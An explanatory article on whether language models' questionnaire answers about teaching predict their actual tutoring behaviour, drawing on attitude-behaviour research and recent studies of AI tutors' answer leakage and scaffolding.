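# Whether AI survey answers about teaching predict how it actually tutors

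## What it means for a survey answer to predict tutoring

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text in reply to text, and many students now use them as tutors. To study how a model teaches, researchers can give it a questionnaire about teaching, or they can record it working with a student and categorize what it does. The questionnaire is much cheaper, and the model's answers usually sound like good teaching, but only evidence from its tutoring can show whether they predict how it tutors.

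A model might rate the statement "tutors should let students find the answer themselves" 5 out of 5, then later help a ninth-grader solve 3x + 5 = 20. The student makes a mistake, gets a hint, asks for the answer, gets another hint, and then begs. The model replies that x is 5. The rating is a survey answer, or stated preference, meaning what a model says it values or would do when asked directly. The reply to the student is enacted behavior, meaning what a model does in a task or conversation, as recorded and coded by someone or something other than the model itself. People's actions often differ from their attitudes too, so a gap here is unsurprising. The important questions are how big the gap is and whether the survey answer still helps predict the tutoring.

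A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word from the text before it. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to give such models psychological tests, divides their training into two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of books, articles and websites. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant, using smaller sets of human-written examples and human ratings of its replies. Post-training probably influences both the survey answers and the tutoring, but it doesn't guarantee that the two will match.

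Whoever deploys the model can then add a system prompt, a standing instruction placed ahead of the conversation, which matters a good deal to how the model tutors. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 14,637 replies that GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, gave to 203 students in a university AI course. The system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant," which doesn't mention teaching. The model gave a complete solution in 55.2% of replies, a detailed explanation in 40.3%, and a hint in 0.3%. (The true share of complete solutions may well be higher, because in a hand-checked sample of 300 replies, the automatic classifier mislabeled 57 solutions as explanations and only 9 explanations as solutions.) By contrast, *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) instructed its tutors to guide the student to the answer and not simply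 give it away. "How the model tutors" therefore means how it tutors under a particular system prompt and with a particular kind of student, and a questionnaire often includes neither.

### Asking a model, and watching it teach

The simplest survey format is the rating scale. In a teacher questionnaire from *From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness* (2025), educators rate from 1 to 5 whether their role is "primarily to facilitate inquiry and independent thought." A researcher can paste an item like this into a prompt and record the model's rating. According to Ye and colleagues, much testing of language models uses questions written for humans and lightly reformatted.

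In a forced choice, the respondent must pick one of two options. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, showed a model pairs of short scenarios, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. In one scenario, an AI shows several examples and lets the learner discover the pattern, while in a contrasting one, the AI explains the rule in full before any practice. Autenrieth presented each pair ten times, five in each order. Swapping the order is sensible because some models tend to pick whichever option is labeled A.

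A situational judgment test is closer to actual tutoring than a question like "do you value independent thinking?" because the respondent has to weigh a real difficulty. The test describes a situation and offers several actions. For example, a student has failed at the same step twice and wants the answer, and the tutor could give a smaller hint, work a similar problem, ask what the student has tried, or state the result. But the test covers only one moment, and someone else has already written the good reply. In a conversation, the model has to come up with a good reply itself on every turn.

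To observe tutoring, coders read a transcript and usually look for scaffolding, which is temporary help, such as a hint or a question, that lets a student do the next step alone. The idea predates chatbots. *When LLM Tutoring Responses Work* (2026) traces it to work by Wood and colleagues on tutoring that keeps learners going while the task remains theirs. Coders also look for answer leakage, which occurs when a tutor gives away the solution the student was supposed to work out.

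Zhao and colleagues score each tutor turn for scaffolding and leaking. The student is a language model prompted to play a struggling, unmotivated pupil who often asks for the answer outright. It is uncertain how closely such students resemble real ones. A turn counts as scaffolded if the tutor asks a specific sub-question that moves the student toward the solution, without answering it. A turn counts as leaking if the tutor states part of the answer, or a key intermediate result, that the student hasn't already produced. The labels are independent, so a turn gets both if the tutor asks a useful question that gives away the step the student was meant to find.

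One of their coded dialogues shows how fine these judgments can be. The student has to name the phase in which water has properties between those of a liquid and a gas. For two turns the tutor, the small model Qwen2.5-7B, asks probing questions and reveals nothing. Then the student guesses "supercritical." The tutor supplies the full term, "supercritical fluid," and explains it. It then asks why the phase has that name and gives the reason in the next sentence. The human coders marked leakage and no scaffolding. The AI judge, a language model that scores another model's output against a written rubric, also marked leakage but gave credit for scaffolding, apparently because the turn contained a question. Across 180 turns the judge agreed well with the humans, at .87 for leakage and .79 for scaffolding, where 1 is perfect agreement. The record of behavior therefore also has some measurement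 error, though not much here.

Other researchers classify tutoring differently. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) uses a five-point scale that runs from direct telling to a well-aimed question that leaves the whole step to the student, and it warns coders not to reward length or polish. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) also codes whether the student accepts the help, resists it ("just tell me"), or tries to get around it, for instance by rephrasing the request. Coding the student's behavior is useful because a tutor that never leaks the answer to a cooperative student may do so readily under pressure. Shao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Scaffolding Collapse in Socratic Tutors via Representation Alignment*, call the slide from guiding to telling "scaffolding collapse." It still occurred in 32% of their adversarial test dialogues after they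 had trained a model to resist it.

A tutor's leak rate per turn is easy to confuse with its leak rate per dialogue, which can be much higher. If a tutor leaks on 5% of its turns and turns are independent, a ten-turn conversation contains at least one leak with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Real turns aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

### Three questions inside the word "predict"

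Someone who asks whether surveys predict tutoring may be asking any of three questions, and evidence on one does little to answer the others.

A school choosing among several products needs to know whether the models with higher survey scores also tutor better. The scores needn't mean anything in themselves, as long as they rank the models correctly. Testing whether they do requires a survey score and a behavior score for each of many models. Asking a single model a thousand questions measures its answers precisely but provides only one data point for the ranking.

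A developer with only one model needs the survey to predict how often that model will guide students, not how it ranks against others. A model that picks the guiding option in 90% of forced choices may not guide in 90% of its turns with students, and a survey can rank models perfectly while getting these rates badly wrong. Suppose three models choose guidance 95%, 90% and 85% of the time on the survey, but guide in 40%, 30% and 20% of their turns. The survey ranks them correctly but overstates every model's rate by at least 55 percentage points. Rating scales make the problem worse, because nobody knows what leakage rate a 4.9 out of 5 should correspond to.

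The last question is whether tutoring improves when a developer retrains a model, or rewrites its system prompt, until it gives better answers about teaching. Even a strong correlation across models can't establish this, because companies that put more effort into post-training might produce models with better survey answers and better tutoring without either one causing the other. To find out, someone has to change the answers and then measure the tutoring again. Ye and colleagues describe research in which the values a model had absorbed in training and the values it expressed on instruction relied on partly distinct internal components. An instruction that produces the right answer on a questionnaire might therefore not change how the model replies to a pleading student.

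### A correlation read as a bet

Researchers usually answer the ranking question with a correlation, r, which ranges from −1 to +1. If each model's survey score is plotted against its behavior score, the points lie on a rising straight line when r is +1 and on a falling one when r is −1. When r is 0, the scores have no straight-line relation.

Predictive validity is how well scores on a measure predict the separate outcome they are meant to predict. Employers check a hiring test this way by correlating applicants' scores with their later job performance. For an AI tutor, the test would be the questionnaire, and the outcome would be its coded behavior in tutoring sessions.

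Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when repeated. It doesn't show that the measure captures the right thing. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is still reliable. Language models can be reliable in one way but not another. Ye and colleagues report that models often answer related items within a personality questionnaire consistently, but give different answers when someone rewords the questions or reorders the options.

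Poor reliability limits prediction because noise in either measure pulls the observed correlation toward zero. If the true correlation between survey answers and tutoring is .6, and reliability is .5 for the survey and .8 for the coding of the tutoring, a researcher should expect to observe a correlation of .6 × √(.5 × .8), or about .38.

Is .38 a lot? Most people have no feel for such numbers, and a bet makes them easier to judge. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) cite evidence that people find effects expressed as probabilities more understandable and more useful than the traditional statistics. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, supplied the conversion. Draw two models at random, look only at their survey scores, and bet that the one with the higher score also behaves better. If both sets of scores follow a joint normal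 distribution (the familiar bell curve, extended to two measures), the bet wins with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula comes from geometry. Subtracting the second model's scores from the first's gives one difference in survey score and one in behavior, which can be plotted as a point on a plane. The bet is won when the two differences have the same sign, which puts the point in the upper right or lower left quadrant. When r = 0, the cloud of possible points is round, and those two quadrants hold half of it. A positive correlation stretches the cloud along the diagonal. Rescaling the plane to make the cloud round again widens the angle of each winning quadrant from π/2 to π/2 + arcsin(r). Adding the two angles and dividing by the full circle, 2π, gives the formula.

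Wuensch (2015), in *CL: The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, tabulates the results and repeats Dunlap's example of fathers' and sons' heights, which correlate at .40. Pick two fathers at random, and the taller one has the taller son 63% of the time. For a school with two tutors on offer, the odds look like this:

| Correlation between survey and tutoring | Chance that the higher-scoring model tutors better |
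|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| .1 | 53% |
| .4 | 63% |
| .5 | 67% |
| .8 | 80% |

If the correlation between survey answers and tutoring quality is .1, a school that uses the survey to choose between two models will do little better than chance. Even at .4, a correlation many psychologists would be pleased to find, it will choose the worse tutor more than one time in three. That may be good enough for deciding which models to test first, but it is weak support for letting one tutor children.

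The formula also assumes random draws from a bell curve. A real shortlist of AI tutors doesn't meet that assumption, and the models on it may be closely related. For example, one of the five tutors that Zhao and colleagues tested is a retrained version of another.

### Five models with nearly the same answer

The bell curve fails most obviously when every model gives almost the same answer. In an invented example, five models fill in a ten-item questionnaire on guided discovery, in which students find the answer with help. Each model gets an average rating out of 5, then fills in the questionnaire again the next day. Coders separately record the share of each model's tutoring turns that give away the answer.

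| Model | Survey, first day | Survey, second day | Turns that leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.9 | 40% |
| B | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5% |
| C | 5.0 | 4.9 | 12% |
| D | 4.8 | 4.9 | 20% |
| E | 4.9 | 4.8 | 30% |

All five models endorse guided discovery about as strongly as the scale permits, but model A leaks eight times as often as model B. Because leakage is bad, ratings from a useful survey would correlate negatively with it. On the first day the correlation is +.23, so models with higher ratings tend to leak slightly more. On the second day it is −.63, which looks like respectable evidence that the survey works. Among pairs of models that aren't tied, the higher score identifies the better tutor in three of eight pairs on the first day and six of seven on the second.

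The tutoring figures are the same in both comparisons, but each model's survey average moved by a tenth of a point. On a ten-item questionnaire, that means one item was answered 4 instead of 5, or the reverse. The differences between models are no larger than the variation within each one, so their order is mostly noise. Making the answers perfectly repeatable wouldn't help either. If all five models scored exactly 5.0 every day, the correlation would be undefined, because its formula divides by the spread of the scores, which would be zero.

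Language models' answers could well bunch in this way. Ye and colleagues describe a tendency to give socially acceptable answers, which inflates models' scores on favorable traits in personality tests. "Students should think for themselves" is a highly acceptable statement, so models may all agree with it. Forced choices between two defensible moves, such as giving a hint or a worked example to a student who has failed three times, are more likely to reveal differences between models.

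Adding a very different model also spreads out the scores, but the stronger correlation it produces is misleading. If a sixth model that rates guided discovery 2.0 and leaks on 90% of its turns were added to the first day's results, the correlation would change from +.23 to −.91. The survey would correctly identify one terrible tutor, which is useful, but it would be no more help than before to a school that had already ruled that model out and was choosing among the other five.

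## How well people's stated attitudes predict their actions, teachers included

Since the 1930s, psychologists and sociologists have compared what people say with what they do, and their results suggest how much a questionnaire about teaching could reveal. Most of this research concerns attitudes, which are favorable or unfavorable evaluations of things such as a policy, a group of people or a way of teaching.

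### LaPiere's journey with a Chinese couple

Between 1930 and 1932, Richard LaPiere, a sociologist at Stanford University, traveled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. Prejudice against Chinese people was common, and he worried about how hotels and restaurants would treat the couple. According to *Attitudes and Behaviour*, a set of lecture slides hosted by Goethe University Frankfurt, the group stopped at 67 places that offered lodging and 184 that served food. Only one of the 251, a run-down auto camp, turned them away. LaPiere thought 72 of the restaurants and cafés treated them better than they treated ordinary customers.

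Six months after each visit, he mailed the establishment a questionnaire that asked, "Will you accept members of the Chinese race as guests in your establishment?" About half replied. He also collected replies from 128 establishments that the group hadn't visited.

| Businesses that replied | Would accept | Unsure | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the group had stayed or eaten at | 1 | 9 | 118 |
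| Those the group had never been to | 1 | 14 | 113 |

More than nine in ten of the visited places that replied said they wouldn't accept Chinese guests, though nearly all had done so when visited. Unvisited places gave similar answers, so the visit probably had little effect on the replies.

The most serious objection is that a desk clerk or waiter served the couple, while the owner or manager probably answered the letter. If so, the study doesn't show anyone acting against their own attitude. A similar problem arises with AI tutors when a researcher surveys the model without the company's system prompt, or surveys an earlier version than the one students use.

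Critics also pointed out that LaPiere's letter referred to "members of the Chinese race," which invited the reader to picture a stereotype, while the actual guests were a charming, well-dressed couple who spoke unaccented English and were usually accompanied by LaPiere, a white American. His presence can't fully explain why they were served, because 31 places served the couple when he wasn't there. Turning someone away in person is also more awkward than writing "no" on a form. And LaPiere asked what the establishment would do, so strictly speaking he measured an intention rather than an attitude.

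LaPiere's numbers can't show whether the questionnaire ranked establishments correctly, because almost every place behaved the same way and almost every reply was the same. But the replies were far off about the rate of refusal. LaPiere was criticizing the questionnaire, which he thought could obtain only "a verbal reaction to an entirely symbolic situation." Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that later writers misread him. They say he showed a gap between true attitudes and what a questionnaire measures, not between true attitudes and behavior.

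### Wicker's pessimism

Sauro, in *Do Attitudes Predict Behavior?*, reports that in 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies comparing attitudes with behavior and found correlations that averaged about .15 and rarely exceeded .30. Wicker concluded that attitudes were more likely to be unrelated or only slightly related to behavior than closely related to it.

*A new perspective on the attitude-behavior relation* (Kruglanski, Baldner and colleagues, 2018) describes some of his evidence. Across fifteen studies of employees, attitudes to work correlated only .14 with employers' ratings of their performance, and one doubtful study had inflated that figure. In a study of factory workers, about 80% attended no union meetings, yet 91% of those non-attendees viewed the union favorably, so a worker's approval of the union was a poor predictor of attendance. The two groups differed more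 on another question, with 69% of attendees but 37% of non-attendees thinking that working conditions had improved since the union arrived.

In another study, a researcher asked white women whether they would pose for a widely distributed photograph with a black man, and later asked them to consent to one. The two responses didn't match for 59% of the women, and the mismatch was greatest among those who had first expressed the most positive attitudes. This is partly because someone who has agreed to everything can only fall short. The result is still a warning for anyone surveying language models, whose answers about teaching tend to be close to the most favorable available.

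### Asking about the same thing that one observes

Many of the attitudes in Wicker's review were much broader than the behavior. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, argued that researchers should describe both by the same four elements: the action, its target, the setting and the time. In the studies they reviewed, attitudes predicted behavior strongly only when at least the action and the target matched closely, a match called compatibility. *Attitude theory and measurement in implementation science*, a review of attitude research in health care, gives the example that what people think of doctors won't predict whether they get a flu vaccination.

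Davidson and Jaccard (1979) tested the principle with married women. They asked about attitudes at four levels of detail, then recorded whether the women used oral contraceptives over the next two years.

| Object of the attitude | Correlation with use |
|---|---|
| Birth control | .08 |
| Oral contraceptives | .32 |
| Using oral contraceptives | .53 |
| Using oral contraceptives during the next two years | .57 |

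The first question predicts poorly because a woman can approve of birth control but use another method or want a child. Naming the pill raised the correlation by .24, and asking about using it added another .21. Specifying the time period added only .04, which fits Ajzen and Fishbein's emphasis on target and action.

The item "Students should think for themselves" is general, like the question about birth control. A more compatible item would ask how good it is to give another hint when a ninth-grader working on 3x + 5 = 20 asks for the answer a third time. A survey built from such items should predict tutoring better, but it would need many more of them because each covers fewer situations. *Progress on theory of planned behavior research*, a review focused on health, says that individual studies support the compatibility principle but calls it a "prominent untested moderator" in that field's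 meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies.

### Averaging over many acts

Researchers can also keep the general attitude question and measure a wider range of behavior. In *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure*, Weigel and Newman (1976) measured the environmental attitudes of residents of a New England town, then gave them chances over the following months to sign petitions, pick up litter and recycle. Attitudes correlated at about .3 on average with single acts and at .62 with an index combining all of them.

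The improvement occurs partly because a single act is a noisy sample of how someone usually behaves. The same is true of a single lesson. The students may be tired, or the topic may suit lecturing. Suppose that one lesson's score has a reliability of only .2, so that a fifth of the variance in scores comes from lasting differences between teachers and the rest from the particular lesson. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k lessons:

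reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one lesson. If r is .2, the reliability of the average over ten lessons is 10 × .2 / (1 + 9 × .2) = 2/2.8, or about .71. This is because, if the total variance for one lesson is 1, .2 comes from the teacher and .8 from the lesson. Averaging ten independent lessons leaves the teacher variance at .2 but cuts the lesson variance to a tenth, or .08. The teacher's share of the remaining variance is then .2/.28, or about .71.

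To see how this affects prediction, suppose a perfectly reliable survey correlates at .6 with how teachers usually teach. The last column gives the odds on the earlier bet that the teacher with the higher survey score also has the better teaching score.

| Lessons observed | Reliability of their average | Correlation with the survey | Chance of winning the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .27 | 59% |
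| 5 | .56 | .45 | 65% |
| 10 | .71 | .51 | 67% |
| 20 | .83 | .55 | 68% |

The survey is equally good in every row, and only the record of teaching improves. A study that compares a survey with one lesson per teacher could therefore find a weak correlation even if the survey is quite informative.

The calculation assumes that the lessons' peculiarities are independent. Ten AI tutoring sessions with the same simulated student and the same equation share many peculiarities, so their average measures the model's general tutoring less reliably than the formula implies. An average also describes usual behavior. A school that mainly wants to know whether a tutor gives in when a student begs needs many records of students begging, because a good average over easy conversations doesn't measure that.

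### What the meta-analyses found

Later reviewers were more optimistic than Wicker. Kraus's 1995 meta-analysis of 88 studies, as Sauro summarizes it, found an average correlation of .38 between attitudes and behavior. Correlations exceeded .5 when researchers measured both at the same level of specificity, and also when the participants weren't college students.

In *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?*, Wallace, Paulson and colleagues (2005) analyzed 1,001 results from 797 studies. They found that attitudes predict actions less well when people feel social pressure to act or find the act difficult. At average levels of pressure and difficulty, the correlation between attitudes and actions was .41.

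Glasman and Albarracín (2006), in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, reported a correlation of .52 between attitudes and behavior across 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants. Their figure is the highest partly because they included only studies in which people formed a new attitude, such as toward an unfamiliar puzzle or a proposed university exam, and then had a chance to act on it. All but one of the studies took place outside everyday settings, mostly in laboratories with college students. Researchers measured the behavior immediately after the attitude in 44% of conditions, and within about two weeks in the rest. A teacher, by contrast, might fill in a survey in August and face a restless class in February.

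| Review | Evidence | Average correlation | Chance of winning the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wicker | 42 studies | about .15 | 55% |
| Kraus | 88 studies | .38 | 62% |
| Wallace and colleagues | 797 studies | .41 | 63% |
| Glasman and Albarracín | 128 conditions, new attitudes | .52 | 67% |

Correlations vary widely around these averages, from −.20 to above .70 in the work that Glasman and Albarracín cite. They found that attitudes predicted behavior better when they were stable, came to mind easily, or were based on direct experience. In the one field study they included, on how students responded to a campus housing problem, attitudes correlated with later actions at .42 among students who had experienced the problem directly and at .04 among those who only knew of it.

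So Wicker was too pessimistic, but even at the highest average correlation, in a comparison of two people, the one with the stronger attitude acts on it less than the other about one time in three. Values, which are broader than attitudes, are only weakly linked to particular choices, in both people and language models. *Attitudes and behavior*, a literature review listed by the University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research, sensibly treats the correlations as large enough to indicate real causes but too small for attitude answers to serve as "mechanical substitutes for behavioral measures."

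### Intentions, other people and control

The theory of planned behavior, which Ajzen developed from his earlier work with Fishbein, tries to explain the rest of the variation. In this theory, the immediate cause of an act is an intention, which depends on three things. The first is the person's attitude to the act, calculated by multiplying how likely each consequence seems by how good or bad it would be, then adding these products. The second is the subjective norm, which is what people who matter to the person would think. The third is perceived behavioral control, which is how able the person feels to perform the act. Control can also affect the act directly.

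A teacher might have a positive attitude to letting students struggle with a problem because she believes it helps them learn. But if her principal wants quiet classrooms and she doubts she can keep thirty students on task, she may never form the intention to try it, or she may form it and give up.

*The theory of planned behaviour and discrete food choices*, a meta-analysis of research on eating, found that attitudes correlated at .54 with intentions, and intentions at .45 with behavior. If attitudes affected eating only through intentions, their correlation with behavior would be the product of the two, or about .24, which is weaker than either.

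How researchers record the behavior matters too. Armitage and Conner (2001), in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, pooled 185 studies and found that the theory accounted for 27% of the variance in behavior, a correlation of .52. It accounted for 31% when people reported their own behavior and 21% when researchers used observation or objective records. One likely reason is that people who describe themselves favorably on one form tend to do so on the next. A survey that asks a language model both what it values and how it tutors could overstate how closely the two match for the same reason.

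Data on observed behavior are also scarcer. *Psychological Predictors of Energy Saving Behavior*, another meta-analysis, found that attitudes correlated at .57 with intentions, .31 with self-reported behavior and .34 with actual behavior. The 95% confidence interval for actual behavior ran from −.10 to .67, which is compatible with anything from no useful relation to a very strong one.

### When acting costs more than agreeing

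The German psychologist Florian Kaiser and colleagues (2010) take a different view in *Reviving Campbell's Paradigm for Attitude Research*, building on an argument Donald Campbell made in 1963 about LaPiere's study. Campbell saw the letter and the visit as two hurdles of different heights. Saying yes to an abstract question about Chinese guests was hard in the 1930s, while serving a pleasant couple already standing at the desk was easy. A business that served the couple but said no by letter was no more inconsistent than a child who passes an easy arithmetic test and fails a hard one. A truly inconsistent business would have said yes by letter and refused in person. Among the places LaPiere visited, only one refused the couple and only one said yes by letter, so at most one business could have been inconsistent in this way.

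In Kaiser's version, the chance of an act depends on the strength of the person's attitude and the cost of the act, where cost includes effort, time, money and embarrassment. If p is the probability that the person does it, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = attitude − cost

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the person acts. It is zero when attitude and cost are equal, which means the person acts half the time. The table applies the formula to two imaginary teachers, one with a strong attitude in favor of guided discovery (2) and one with a weaker attitude (0).

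| Act | Cost | Stronger attitude | Weaker attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a survey that students should find answers themselves | −3 | 99% | 95% |
| Asking a guiding question in a calm lesson | 0 | 88% | 50% |
| Withholding the answer from a pleading class just before the bell | 3 | 27% | 5% |

Both teachers almost always agree with the statement, so the survey barely distinguishes them, although they teach quite differently. Neither is being dishonest. Agreeing takes little effort, and the first teacher's stronger attitude shows only when acting on it requires some sacrifice. Adding items that are harder to endorse would improve the survey, such as one about guiding a student even if the lesson runs out of time and the student leaves annoyed.

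The formula may also explain why Wallace and colleagues found weaker correlations when people were under pressure or the act was difficult. If an act is so difficult that hardly anyone does it, or the pressure is so strong that nearly everyone does, people with different attitudes behave alike.

Critics can fairly call this somewhat circular, because Kaiser infers the attitude from what people do, including what they say. Attitude and behavior therefore can't diverge in the sense other psychologists mean. The model is still testable, because it requires the acts to have roughly the same order of difficulty for everybody. That may not hold for teachers, since one finds silence in class unbearable and another finds group work exhausting. Language models don't get tired or embarrassed, but they may still be much less likely to guide students in some situations than in others, and researchers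 can measure by how much.

### Teachers who say one thing and teach another

The best-known case of a teacher whose practice differed from her stated views is a second-grade teacher in California whom David Cohen called Mrs. Oublier in *A Revolution in One Classroom* (1990). The state wanted teachers to replace drill in mathematics with teaching for understanding. Mrs. Oublier welcomed the reform and believed that she had transformed her teaching. When Cohen watched her lessons, he saw that she had introduced physical objects to count with, estimation exercises and group seating, all new to her teaching. But she used them as if mathematics consisted of right and wrong answers. She seldom asked students to explain their thinking, and she used the groups mostly to hand out materials and keep order.

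Cohen didn't think the teacher was insincere. She compared her lessons with the worksheets she had used before, and by that standard she had changed a great deal, whereas Cohen compared them with what the reformers wanted. She could have given every approved answer on a questionnaire about the reform and meant it, because she and the reformers understood the same words differently.

One teacher can't show how common this is, but a much larger study found something similar. *The TIMSS Videotape Classroom Study* (Stigler et al., 1999) filmed eighth-grade mathematics lessons in Germany, Japan and the United States. About 70% of the American teachers said that their filmed lesson reflected current ideas about teaching mathematics at least a fair amount. Yet the researchers judged that Japanese lessons came closer to those ideas in several ways. American teachers often cited features such as group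 work or real-world problems, which a lesson can include without requiring much thought from students.

Other teachers know how they would like to teach but find it too difficult. Raymond (1997), in *Inconsistency Between a Beginning Elementary School Teacher's Mathematics Beliefs and Teaching Practice*, followed a new teacher for ten months through interviews and observations. The teacher's lessons were more traditional than her beliefs about how to teach, and closer to her beliefs about mathematics itself. Raymond identified shortages of time and resources, standardized tests and student behavior as possible reasons, all of which are costs in Kaiser's sense.

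Teachers' reports still have some use. Mayer (1999), in *Measuring Instructional Practice*, compared what algebra teachers reported on a survey with what observers saw in their classrooms. Answers about individual practices were often unreliable, but a score that combined many practices did distinguish teachers who used the reformers' methods more from those who used them less. So aggregating survey answers helps too, at least when the items cover what teachers do and not only what they believe.

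### From training lessons to real tutoring sessions

The closest human parallel to surveying an AI tutor is *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* (Thomas, Kamikazi and colleagues, 2026), a study of 86 paid undergraduates who tutored middle school students in mathematics over video calls. The tutors took six short online lessons, each on one skill: praising effectively, reacting to errors, finding out what a student knows, affirming a correct attempt, asking questions that guide thinking, and prompting students to explain. Each lesson described a situation and asked the tutor what to do and why, using multiple-choice and open questions. The tutor then read the recommended approach and answered similar questions about a new situation.

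The researchers compared lesson scores with transcripts of the tutors' real sessions. They used Gemini-2.5-pro, a Google model, first to identify transcripts with an opportunity to use the skill, then to assess whether the tutor had used it well. When a student made an error, the tutor got credit for asking the student to explain or think again, but not for supplying the answer or pointing out the mistake directly. This left 405 pairings of a tutor's lesson score with real sessions that called for the skill.

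A tutor who scored one standard deviation higher in a lesson scored .25 standard deviations higher in the sessions. Treated as a correlation, that figure means the bet from earlier wins about 58% of the time. For single skills, the correlations ranged from −.02 for reacting to errors to .28 for giving praise, and only those for praise and for affirming correct attempts were statistically significant. Part of the overall figure, which is close to the top of that range, may reflect differences between skills, because a skill that almost every tutor handles well in a lesson may also be easy in a session. Such differences don't help a school choose between tutors.

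High initial scores probably weakened the correlations. On three of the six skills, tutors averaged between 92% and 98% before receiving any instruction, which left little room to tell them apart. The AI scoring also added noise. On ten transcripts that two researchers also coded, the model's agreement with them, corrected for chance, ranged from 0 to 1 depending on the skill. The zeros are less worrying than they look, because this statistic can be near zero despite high agreement when nearly every transcript gets the same code. With only ten transcripts, changing one label can also move it from .38 to .74. Tutors chose which sessions to upload, so the more confident ones may have contributed more.

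Open answers predicted the sessions better than multiple-choice answers did. The researchers compared statistical models by AIC, a measure of fit on which lower is better. The model using only open answers scored 1130.0, and the one using only multiple-choice answers scored 1150.0. Averaging both kinds of answer gave 1129.7, so the multiple-choice questions added almost nothing. Writing a reply is closer to tutoring than recognizing a good one is, which is a reason to doubt surveys that only let a language model choose "A" or "B."

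Better lesson scores didn't clearly lead to better tutoring. Scores rose 7.4% from the first set of questions to the second, and the share of opportunities that tutors handled well rose from 65.5% before the training to 68.1% afterward. But tutors were improving gradually over the semester anyway, and Thomas and colleagues found no jump when the training took place.

The lessons tested whether tutors knew a good move, not whether they valued it. A tutor can know that a guiding question is best and still give the answer to get through the session. A survey of values is less closely related to behavior than these lessons were, so the correlation of .25 is, if anything, an optimistic estimate of how well a survey would predict what similar tutors do. Thomas and colleagues contrast their result with medical simulation training, where correlations with real performance reach about .6. They attribute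 the difference to the fact that tutors in a lesson are told when a particular skill is needed, while in a real session they have to notice it themselves.

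## GPT-5.1 asked to choose between ways of teaching

Thomas and colleagues could compare human tutors' answers in a lesson with what they did in real sessions. Autenrieth has only answers, more than 100,000 of them, all from a November 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. He wanted to know which educational values the model favors, how consistently it favors them, and whether education experts agree with it.

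### What the experts wanted from an AI system

The survey questions came from a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and see the group's earlier answers before responding again. In the first round, ten experts from fields such as educational science, computer science and media education met for a half-day workshop to discuss which values an AI system must have before anyone uses it for teaching. The analysis of their discussion produced 48 principles in eight areas.

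In the second round, 23 experts rated the importance of each principle from 1 to 9. A principle reached consensus if at least 70% of the experts rated it 8 or 9 and the middle half of the ratings spanned no more than one point. Twenty-nine principles met both criteria, including all seven about how students build understanding, such as encouraging critical thinking, tolerating errors and allowing time for deep learning. None of the four principles about emotions did.

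Only 17 of the experts answered the third round. More concrete wording produced consensus on two more principles, but 88% of individual ratings stayed the same. A new question was about what an AI should do when a student is under stress. One expert wanted the AI to give emotional support itself, eight wanted it to recognize the stress and refer the student to a person, and eight thought both approaches mattered, depending on the context.

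### Ten answers to each of 10,296 questions

For each principle, Autenrieth used three short scenarios: one that follows the principle, one that is neutral, and one that goes against it. The 144 scenarios form 10,296 pairs (144 × 143 / 2). With ten answers per pair, the survey took 102,960 requests to the model.

The prompt, "Which of the following states would you prefer?", comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which used the method to study models' preferences on other subjects, including politics. The prompt doesn't tell the model to act as a teacher or mention a student.

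GPT-5.1 chose the same scenario all ten times in 74% of the pairs and split its choices evenly in 10%. An even split can mean that the model has no preference or that it always replied "A", since each scenario came first in half the requests. Autenrieth treats both cases as indifference, as Mazeika and colleagues did.

### Turning choices into utilities

To summarize all these choices, Autenrieth used a Thurstonian utility model, which goes back to a 1927 paper by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. A utility is a number for how strongly the language model favors a scenario. In a Thurstonian model this number isn't fixed. It varies from one comparison to the next around an average, μ, with a variance, σ², and the scenario that happens to have the higher utility at that moment wins. The probability that scenario x beats scenario y is

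P(x beats y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The formula works because the difference between two independent, normally distributed numbers is also normally distributed. Its average is the difference between their averages, and its variance is the sum of their variances. Scenario x wins whenever this difference is above zero.

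Suppose the average utility of x is 1 higher than that of y, and both variances are 1. The value in parentheses is then 1/√2, or about .71. About 76% of a bell curve lies below that value, so the model should choose x about 76% of the time. If both variances were 4, the same difference in averages would lower this to 64%. If the variances were 1 and the average utility of x were 3 higher, the model should choose x 98% of the time.

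A computer adjusts the averages and variances of all 144 scenarios until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible. Only the differences between utilities matter, since adding 10 to every scenario's utility would leave each probability unchanged. A utility of +5 for asking guiding questions therefore does not measure how often the model asks them.

### What GPT-5.1 preferred

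The estimated utilities ran from −9.65 to +6.62. These are some of the scenarios from the top and bottom of the ranking:

| Rank | Scenario | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adapting automatically to a visual impairment | +6.62 |
| 2 | Exploring a learner's unusual ideas | +5.17 |
| 3 | Using examples from various regions of the world | +5.15 |
| 5 | Asking "What do you notice?" so that the learner finds the pattern | +5.07 |
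| 140 | Classifying students by performance | −6.33 |
| 142 | Sorting learners by cultural background | −6.85 |
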